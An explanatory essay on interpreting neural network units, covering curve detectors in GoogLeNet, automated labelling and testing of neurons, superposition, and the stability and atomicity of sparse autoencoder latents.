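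One of the researchers then scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confident he was in a label and how well the interval fitted it. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, so he could not suggest what the typical neuron responded to. This is good evidence that the latents' meanings extend below their strongest activations, although only one person did the scoring.

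The meanings did become less clear at weaker activations. One latent responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise without human judgement. Arabic makes up 98% of the tokens that activate this latent above 5, but only 25% of those that barely activate it. Weak activations still carry information, because 25% is nearly 200 times Arabic's 0.13% share of the training text, but someone who treated them as a sign of Arabic would be wrong most of the time.

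Bricken and colleagues argue that the strongest activations matter most because they have a larger effect on the model's output, and most of this latent's total activation comes from Arabic text. Their argument is reasonable for this latent but does not hold in general, since Oikarinen and Weng found that the few strongest inputs account for very little of a channel's total effect in an image model.

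Sampling the whole range has since become part of automated labelling. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer sees up to ten of the texts that activate the latent most, plus five from each activation quartile. The test uses texts from all four quartiles and texts that leave the latent inactive. Some of the inactive texts are hard cases, chosen because they activate another latent with a similar direction. A text about 2001 could be a hard case for a latent that detects "2000", so the test can catch the kind of mistake that Huang and colleagues described.

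Sampling by quartile and sampling by equal activation intervals give very different samples. Suppose a latent activates on 1,000 tokens, with 900 activations below 1 and the other 100 spread evenly between 1 and 10. If we sample equally from ten intervals of equal width, 90% of the sample will have an activation above 1. If we sample equally from the four quartiles, only about 10% will. Sampling by interval shows how the meaning changes with activation strength, while sampling by quartile shows what usually activates the latent. A label can do well on one sample and badly on the other, so a score means little unless we know how the researchers chose the texts.

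Neither kind of sample protects against the BERT illusion, because both come from a single corpus. If neuron 221's weaker activations also followed the Quora pattern, reading them would only have made the label "song meanings" seem better supported. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several corpora. Optimised prompts can also help, since they are not limited to what a corpus contains, as the latent for celebrities showed.

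## What further evidence can show what a neuron detects?

Besides collecting inputs that activate a unit, researchers can design inputs to test a particular label, read the weights that produce the activation, or change the activation and see how this affects the output. The most thorough study of this kind examines the ten curve detectors in layer 3b of GoogLeNet. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these channels detect curves, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues describe the experiments in detail in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

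*Curve Detectors* separates the statement "these channels detect curves" into four claims, and no single experiment supports all of them. The claims are that the channels respond to curves themselves rather than to something that tends to accompany curves, that they respond to many kinds of curves, that they have no important second function, and that together they cover every orientation.

### Images and photographs

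Activation maximisation produced curves every time, even with a diversity term. If the channel responded about equally to curves and to something unrelated, as GoogLeNet's cat-and-car unit responds to both cats and cars, at least one image would probably have shown something else. But this result covers only the strongest activations.

To study the rest of the range, Cammarata sampled more than 800 images for channel 3b:379, taking equal numbers from intervals across the channel's range, and sorted them by hand without seeing their activations. Strong activations reliably came from curves at the right orientation, and weak ones often came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation produced the most negative values, which the network then replaced with zero.

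The channel is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs. For example, if one image out of 1,000 produces an activation of 500 and 100 others produce an activation of 5, the single image contributes as much to the average as the 100 combined. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the channel's total activation.

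The researchers attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. Faint curves were hard to label, partly because Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves. To find curves he had missed, the team multiplied the activations in the previous layer by their weights to 3b:379 and visualised the result. Many of the images showed subtle curves. This check could be circular, because weights that pick out curves could also make noise look like a curve.

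### Drawing and rotating curves

Photographs of clocks strongly activate channel 3b:379, but a clock isn't necessary. Simple drawings containing only a curve raised the channel's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changes in colour and brightness made little difference.

The researchers also drew angles to check whether the channel responded to any shape with edges at the right tilt. An angle activated it somewhat when one arm lay along the preferred curve. The activation increased as they gradually rounded the corner, so the channel prefers curves but responds partially to straight edges.

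In another test, they rotated photographs that activated one of the channels. Its activation gradually fell as the activation of the channel for the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the channels detect rotated versions of the same thing. The channels leave gaps between orientations, and other units fill some of these gaps by responding to curves at two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in the gaps.

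The drawings also revealed behaviour you would not expect from the label "curve detector". Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The channels respond more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. Nobody knows why, though the spokes of wheels and the marks on clock faces may explain it.

### Reading and rebuilding the circuit

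However many images researchers try, the channel may respond to something they haven't tested, but its weights provide evidence about untested inputs. The 3b curve detectors draw mainly on simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights between an early curve detector and a 3b detector for the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the strong positive ones trace the shape of the curve. Short curves in the right places therefore combine to activate the detector for a longer one. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation, but they didn't understand the role of many small weights.

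The next layer uses the curve detectors to build units that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This fits the label "curve detector" well, and would be harder to explain if the channels detected clocks.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, using the method they thought GoogLeNet had learned. The resulting curve neurons approximated GoogLeNet's across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test because choosing the weights requires a precise idea of how the detector works. But the comparison used drawn curves, so it could not show whether GoogLeNet's neurons also respond to something other than curves. Olah and colleagues accept that the evidence as a whole does not rule out that they do so on rare occasions.

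### Why few neurons get this treatment

The team expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them. GoogLeNet has thousands of other channels, and curves are unusually easy to study because they are easy to draw and their detectors are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels. To test a dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering heads from different angles with a 3D model, but they concede that some of these tests take a lot of effort for more abstract features.

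*Curve Detectors* argues that such effort is usually unnecessary, because visualisations and photographs reveal the main function of most neurons at a glance. This was true of the curve detectors, but we know that only because of months of further work. The same article describes a less obvious case, channel 4a:406, which seems to detect upward-facing curves but also has a puzzling response at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

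### Turning a label into new inputs

Creating new inputs that fit a label and measuring whether they activate the unit is easier to automate than the rest of this work. An image generator can draw far more than curves, so researchers don't need to write a drawing program for each label.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) does this for neurons in the second-to-last layer of image classifiers:

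1. Keep only neurons with a clear preference, meaning that their 99th-percentile activation is more than ten times the median.
2. Crop and cluster the 20 photographs that most activate the neuron.
3. Use CLIP to choose the two phrases from a fixed list that best match each cluster.
4. Have an image generator draw pictures from each phrase, and count how many of them activate the neuron more than 99% of ordinary photographs do.

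The share in the last step is the phrase's activation rate. For neuron 162 of the classifier ResNet-18, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed to fit the photographs. The first phrase had an activation rate of 26% and the second 98%, so the test showed that the first was a poor label.

For ResNet-50, the method's average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best rival. The size of this lead is misleading, because the method discards phrases that score below the average and then recalculates the average from the rest. If four phrases score 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, discarding the last two raises the average from 60% to 85% without improving any label. Without this verification step, the method scored 73%, which is fairer to compare with 58%. Even that score may be helped by skipping neurons that have no clear preference.

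A high activation rate doesn't show that a label is complete. If a neuron responds to all dogs, the label "greyhound" could get a perfect score. The generated pictures also contain more than the phrase describes. A generator prompted for a curly dense coat may well draw a whole poodle, and a neuron that detects dogs' faces would then also pass the test for that phrase. The drawn curves did not have this problem.

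The test also depends on which images the generator can produce. For a network trained on satellite images, the generated images looked quite unlike real ones, and the average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes.

### An agent that runs experiments

Changing only one thing in a picture can help show whether a unit responds to a coat or to the dog wearing it. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent that can make such edits. It uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to write programs that run experiments on a unit. MAIA usually starts with the 15 photographs that activate the unit most. It then generates or edits images, for instance by adding antelope horns to a horse, measures the activations and revises its hypothesis. It can also have a fresh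 copy of GPT-4V describe the images without access to the earlier experiments.

Real neurons have no correct labels to check against, so the researchers built 85 artificial ones from an object detector. Some respond to one thing, such as stripes, some to either of two things, such as trains or instruments, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges then chose which of two labels was closer to the correct one. They preferred MAIA's labels 73% of the time over those of MILAN, which describes the photographs that activate a neuron most but runs no experiments. They preferred MAIA's labels 53% of the time over those of human experts with the same tools, though the experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons.

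A more practical test used a ResNet-18 trained to recognise four breeds of dog, each usually pictured against a particular kind of background. The test pictures had different backgrounds. MAIA examined 50 neurons and selected 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier using only these neurons was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 neurons chosen at random. MAIA's findings about the neurons evidently also held for new pictures.

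Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human supervision, because it was prone to confirmation bias and drew conclusions from too few images. The image tools also sometimes failed to follow its instructions. MAIA used GPT-4V, a model from 2023, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

Cost is another limitation. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with the cheaper GPT-4o and reports costs of about $65 for describing 100 neurons of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of a vision transformer. The first run produced no description for roughly 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and 20 of the transformer neurons, so these had to be run again. Even at the ResNet-50 rate, describing a million neurons would cost about $650,000.

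### The same inputs, different effects

Experiments that only measure activations cannot distinguish two units whose activations are the same for every input. Suppose two such units in a language model both activate on text about business rivalry. The first increases the logit for "war" and the second increases the logit for "profit", so they make different next words more likely even though their top-activating texts are the same.

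Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Increasing its activation, however, makes the model write about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which the inputs alone would not have suggested.

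The simplest way to study a unit's effect is to remove it, which is called ablation. Oikarinen and Weng did this by setting channels to zero. DeepMind (2018) explains that deleting a neuron should greatly reduce a classifier's performance if the neuron is important, but have little effect otherwise. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, removing neuron 39 of ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes, reduces accuracy mostly for cat categories. This shows that the network uses the neuron to recognise cats, but removing a neuron that detected cats' fur might have had the same effect. If removing a neuron makes no difference, other neurons may be supplying the same information.

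Amplification, by contrast, fixes a unit's activation at a high value. It is especially informative in a language model, where the effect appears as words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify a feature while the model processes 32 random passages, record which tokens' logits change most on average, and have another model write a label based on those tokens.

Their second method doesn't need to run the model on any text. It applies the model's final step directly to the feature's direction *v*:

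*w* = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling of the activations, and the matrix *W* turns activations into a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The largest entries of *w* indicate which tokens the feature promotes. This method takes very little compute, but it doesn't account for how later layers use the feature.

In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature, according to the label, and five that should not. The label passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the model being studied continued openings such as "I think" while the feature was amplified, and did so again for each of two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, with a one in three chance of guessing correctly. The table shows how often labels passed for sparse autoencoder latents in Google's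 Gemma 2 and for neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1. The latents come from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

| Basis of the label | Gemma latents: inputs | Gemma latents: outputs | Llama neurons: inputs | Llama neurons: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating texts | 57% | 49% | 86% | 37% |
| Final step applied to the direction | 50% | 57% | 71% | 46% |
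| Amplification | 45% | 55% | 74% | 44% |
| All three | 67% | 65% | 86% | 42% |

For the Llama neurons, labels based on top-activating texts predicted inputs well but were hardly better than guessing for outputs. For latents in Llama's residual stream, however, labels based on inputs passed the output test 72% of the time, about as often as labels based on amplification. Combining all three kinds of evidence clearly helped with the Gemma latents, but less so with the Llama neurons.

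The researchers also compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 Gemma latents whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the latents, and the output label was a more general version of the input label for 23%. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

Evidence about a latent's outputs can help find unknown inputs that activate it. Some latents are "dead", meaning that no text in the dataset activates them. For 1,850 dead latents in Gemma 2, the team built prompts from the tokens that each latent seemed to affect. The prompts activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in another part of the model. Most of the successful prompts were a start marker followed by a single token, so they show that these latents can be activated but provide little evidence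 about when ordinary text would activate them.

Amplification, like a synthetic image, may force an activation that no ordinary input produces. Gur-Arieh and colleagues choose amplification levels that change the model's predictions by a fixed amount, which makes features comparable but does not make the activations natural. Token-based labels also work poorly for features that are hard to put into words, such as a position in the text.

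### Showing synthesised images to brains

In an artificial network, we know that a synthetic image activates its unit, because the search measures the activation. Neuroscientists cannot compute gradients through a living brain, so they often optimise an image on a model of the brain. Showing the image to an animal then tests the model's prediction.

Three groups published such experiments in 2019. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used one layer of an artificial network to predict the responses of sites in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system, and synthesised images to maximise the predicted responses. When monkeys saw these images, activity at the targeted sites rose above the levels that natural images produced. Walker and colleagues did a similar experiment with neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice. The synthesised images excited the neurons more than control images did, and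 contained patterns more complex than the stripes that neuroscientists had expected these neurons to prefer.

Ponce and colleagues had no model of the neurons they recorded. They used XDream, a closed loop of an image generator and a genetic algorithm (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020, *XDream*). The monkey sees a set of generated images, the algorithm keeps and recombines the codes of those that excite the neuron most, and the generator draws the next set from the new codes. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that the generator had the same kind of training as the one Nguyen and colleagues used for artificial neurons. Some of the resulting images resembled animals or familiar people, and others fitted no obvious category.

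Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, extended the approach to people. They predicted brain-scanner recordings from the activations of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet, and synthesised images to excite each of five brain regions. In both participants, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those for other regions. The difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person but only for the face region in the other. Images based on the average of four people also produced significant differences in three regions when shown to four new people. These results are stronger evidence that such images can excite real brains than Bladon and Bent's images for TRIBE v2, which had only raised predicted activity.

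These experiments confirm that the images excite their targets, but not that any particular label is correct. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no relation in meaning. A single neuron might respond to images of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It may detect a small pattern that all three contain, but people looking at whole objects could easily miss it.

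Models have sometimes suggested patterns that neuroscientists could then describe. Neuroscience News' *AI Models Predict New Vision Mechanisms in Real Brains* reports on two-part neurons that respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which help separate an object from its background. These neurons resemble GoogLeNet's high-low frequency detectors.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) automates the search for such descriptions for neurons in monkeys. AI models propose verbal hypotheses and test them on "digital twins", models fitted to individual neurons. Researchers can screen millions of images on a twin, compared with hundreds or thousands in a conventional experiment. But a twin can be wrong about images unlike those used to fit it, so a label that passes tests on the twin still needs to be tested on the living neuron.

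## Is a feature a neuron, a direction or an entry in a learned dictionary?

A label can pass a series of tests even if the unit it describes is not one of the network's own features. In most of the experiments on image models, researchers explained single neurons or channels, because the architecture already defines them. Researchers who study language models now mostly explain directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. One way to test whether neurons deserve this attention is to compare them with random directions.

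### Neurons against random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in the same layer, using AlexNet and a network that reads handwritten digits. They collected the pictures that most activated a neuron and those that scored highest along a random direction. Both sets of pictures looked coherent. For example, the pictures for one neuron showed digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction showed digits with a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the activation space as a whole carries the meaning, and that individual neurons are no better than random combinations of neurons.

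They judged the pictures by eye and looked only at those that produced the highest activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues later got the same result with sentences in BERT, which they attributed partly to similar inputs clustering in activation space. The 2013 result therefore does not show that a random direction detects anything as reliably as a neuron does.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a stricter measure. They collected pictures in which people had marked the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, legs and stripes. For each channel, they found the level that its activation exceeds only 0.5% of the time and marked the parts of every picture above that level. They then compared the marked area with the area of each concept:

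score = area of overlap / total area covered by either

Suppose a channel marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 60, and 20 pixels are in both. The score is 20/140, or 0.14. Bau and colleagues counted any channel with a score above 0.04 as a detector, and summarised each layer by the number of different concepts its channels detected.

They applied this measure to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Then they rotated the layer's activation space at random, which replaced every channel with a random mixture of all 256. The rotated layer detected 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The rotation loses no information, since a network that undoes it before the next layer produces the same outputs as the original. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, also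 reports a significant drop for an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

A threshold of 0.04 is low, since two areas of 100 pixels each pass it with an overlap of only 8 pixels. But Bau and colleagues used the same threshold before and after the rotation, and they report that other thresholds led to the same conclusions. I would therefore trust their result over the 2013 one and conclude that neurons in these image networks match human concepts far more often than random directions do. However, random directions are a weak baseline, and the experiment doesn't show whether some carefully chosen directions would do better than the neurons.

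### Privileged bases

Neurons can be special because the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each neuron separately. Its effect therefore depends on which directions are the axes. If two neurons have the values (1, −1), the ReLU turns them into (1, 0). If we first rotate the space by 45 degrees, the values become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again.

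Elhage and colleagues say such a layer has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture sets the layer's axes apart from other directions. A property that lies along an axis can pass through the ReLU without mixing with others, so training may favour that alignment.

Other parts of a network, such as a language model's token embeddings, have no privileged basis. If we multiply all the embeddings by an invertible matrix *M* and adjust the next weights by *M*⁻¹, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate has changed. It therefore makes little sense to ask what any one coordinate means. The same is roughly true of the model's residual stream.

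A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it. GoogLeNet's layers have a privileged basis, and the network still contains the unit that responds to both cats and cars.

### The linear representation hypothesis

If features need not be neurons, they might still be directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues divide into two claims: that activations break down into features people can understand independently, and that each feature has its own direction. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths *x*₁, *x*₂, …, the activations are

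*h* = *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

where *W*₁ is the direction of feature 1. A neuron is the special case in which *W*ᵢ lies along an axis. "Linear" describes only the step from features to activations. How the network works out from the pixels that a dog is present can be as complicated as it likes.

The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. The way neurons compute is also a reason to expect such directions. A neuron in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum of the current activations, so it can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. A feature encoded in a more complicated way would take several layers to read.

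### Five features in two dimensions

A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Superposition gets around this limit with directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a network small enough to draw. The input *x* lists the strengths of five made-up features, and the network has to squeeze them into two numbers and then recover all five:

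*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *b* is a list of five constants called biases. When all the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in directions that form a regular pentagon.

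Suppose the five directions have length 1 and lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. (This layer has no privileged basis, so the pentagon could be turned to any angle.) If one feature is present at full strength, the two neurons have these activations:

| Feature present | Angle | Horizontal neuron | Vertical neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Second | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Third | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
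| Fourth | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Fifth | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Of these inputs, the second feature activates the vertical neuron most. Someone who looked only at that input would label the neuron with the second feature and miss the third, which activates it more than half as strongly. The neuron is polysemantic, but each feature still has its own direction.

To recover a feature, the network multiplies *h* by that feature's direction, adds the bias and applies the ReLU. Suppose only the second feature is present. Multiplying by its own direction gives 1, by its two neighbours' directions 0.31, and by the other two −0.81. The four values for the absent features are interference. The ReLU removes the negative ones. A bias of −0.31 reduces the neighbours' values to zero but leaves 0.69 for the second feature, so the network recovers the right feature but understates its strength. Lengthening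 the directions to 1.20 and changing the bias to −0.45 corrects this, so that a feature at full strength comes out as 1 and all the others as 0.

This stops working when features appear together. Suppose the second and fourth features are both present, again with directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.31. Each cancels most of the other, so both outputs are 0 after the bias and the ReLU. The third feature's direction lies between theirs, so it receives 0.31 from each, and its output after the bias is 0.31. The network therefore outputs only the third feature, which was absent from the input.

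Superposition therefore helps only if such collisions are rare. When each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, two or more appear together in about 8% of inputs. Without the ReLU, superposition never helps, because every overlap adds to the error. A space with more dimensions can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

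The toy model proves that superposition can happen and explains why polysemantic neurons would be unavoidable in a network with more features than neurons. But its designers decided what the features were and how often they appeared, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

### Sparse autoencoders

If real networks do use superposition, the problem is to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. Sparse autoencoders do this by learning a large set of directions, called a dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the study behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature, compute the activation of latent *i* as

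*f*ᵢ(*x*) = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

and rebuild the language model's activations *x* from the latents as

*x̂* = *b* + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ detects the latent, *d*ᵢ is its direction, and *b* and *c*ᵢ are constants. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*x*) ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, penalises activity, so most latents stay at zero on most tokens. This term includes the length of *d*ᵢ because training could otherwise shrink every activation and lengthen every direction to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the activations sparser.

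The team trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

Neurons in earlier layers feed into the residual stream, so Templeton and colleagues checked whether the latents were copies of them. They compared a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, label 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predict their activations from the labels. Its predictions were clearly better for the latents. When the researchers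 read examples for 50 latents and 50 neurons, they found that the neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

Some latents also affect the model's output in ways that fit their labels. One activates on misspelt variable names in code, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the team set it to a high activation, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to a negative value on code with a bug, Claude answered as if the bug were not there.

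This is good evidence that latents are easier to understand than neurons in this model. But part of the advantage comes from the objective, because the penalty selects for latents that are active on few tokens, and rare events are easier to describe briefly. A latent can be easy to describe without matching a division in the network's own activations.

### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary often lacks some of a smaller one's entries, although it should contain them all, plus some the smaller one had no room for, if dictionaries list the network's own features. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting.

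In a related problem, absorption, a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one activates instead. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give the example of a latent for "starts with L" that stays inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. The label "starts with L" would fit every text that activates the general latent, so reading those texts would not reveal that it misses "lion".

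*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows the size of such gaps in dictionaries for a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of cases on which a latent was active.

| Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a", from 512 latents | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
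| "a", from 2,048 latents | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| "ab", from 2,048 latents | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |

In the larger dictionary, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, and the latent for "a" does not activate in most of those cases. It still activates on every "ah", which has no latent of its own.

### Are latents complete and atomic?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (none of its units divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between dictionaries trained on GPT-2. When they added latents from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, some improved the reconstruction, including one that responds to "make sure", so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated what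 was already there.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 "meta-latents". For the Albert Einstein latent, these included meta-latents for science, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E.

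The sparsity penalty may explain such compounds. Suppose a model stores "German" and "scientist" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. If each has its own latent, a German scientist adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can represent the combination with an activation of 1.41, which adds only 1.41. If German scientists come up often enough, training favours the compound, even if the model itself represents the two properties separately.

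The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving nearly half unexplained. Being able to write a direction as a sum also doesn't show that the network builds it that way, and GPT-2 may well use "Einstein" as a unit. The experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that a larger dictionary automatically gets closer to the smallest parts.

### Different runs, different latents

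Paulo and Belrose tested how much the random numbers at the start of training matter. They trained two sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, first by comparing the vectors that detect each latent and then by comparing the directions that rebuild the activations. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

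Only 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these latents were poorly labelled, but some were labelled well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

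Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that good training can make runs agree. They report a score of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the rest to zero. But this score is the average cosine between paired latents, not the share of pairs above a threshold, so the two results are compatible. For example, if half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the latents would count as shared.

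The training method also matters, but results on artificial data are evidently a poor guide to which method is most consistent on real models. Song and colleagues found TopK much better than the standard method at recovering known features from artificial data. On real models, Paulo and Belrose found that the L1 penalty gave more stable latents than TopK, and *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also ranks TopK last for consistency.

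In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They compared only the latents' directions, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Unstable latents also responded to fragments of words more often than stable ones did.

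Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. For example, two runs can learn the same plane but use different pairs of axes for it, which makes the plane reproducible even though the individual latents are not.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Almost no latents were stable, yet automatic labels could still score well, so measuring stability can reveal a failure that label scores miss. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability for every dictionary, and note that often fewer than half the latents reappear when training is repeated from a different random start.

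### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues give the most developed defence of the idea that real features lie behind the varying latents. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed set, and that the inputs are varied enough to cover every combination of *K* directions. Under some technical conditions, they prove that this set is unique in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* directions. They also prove that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should still recover the most common ones.

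The proof assumes the linear representation hypothesis and so cannot support it, but tests of the theory's predictions can. The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones. In two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, an older way of finding directions, the overlap was at most 15%.

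The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. The latent for "a" did return, becoming less accurate as the dictionary grew and then more accurate again. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the researchers let small dictionaries use as many latents per text as the largest, so splitting may come mostly from too strict a limit on the number of active latents.

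Leask and colleagues and Peng and colleagues disagree about whether the compound latents are in large dictionaries or small ones. Leask and colleagues describe "Einstein" in a large dictionary as a compound of simpler latents in a small one. Peng and colleagues point to a latent in a small dictionary that responds to mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, each of which has a separate latent in the largest dictionary. Both patterns may be real. Comparing directions cannot settle which set is more basic, because if direction C is the sum of A and B, then A is also C minus B. Experiments would have to show which directions the network's later layers respond to separately.

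The new results make it hard to dismiss common latents as accidents of training. But the results come from embedding models and may not hold for the layers inside a chatbot. A direction can also recur because of structure in the texts, even if the network doesn't use that direction.

### Circles

Some features may need more than one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a list of one or more numbers to some of the inputs. A feature with several numbers is reducible if a rotation and shift can separate it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds an example of parts that are never active together.

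A circle is a good candidate. If a point on a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin has a horizontal coordinate of 1, its vertical coordinate must be 0. The two coordinates are therefore not independent, and rotating the circle doesn't change that.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape they formed. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay around a circle in the right order. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B. Someone who read the latents one by one might label each of them well without noticing the circle.

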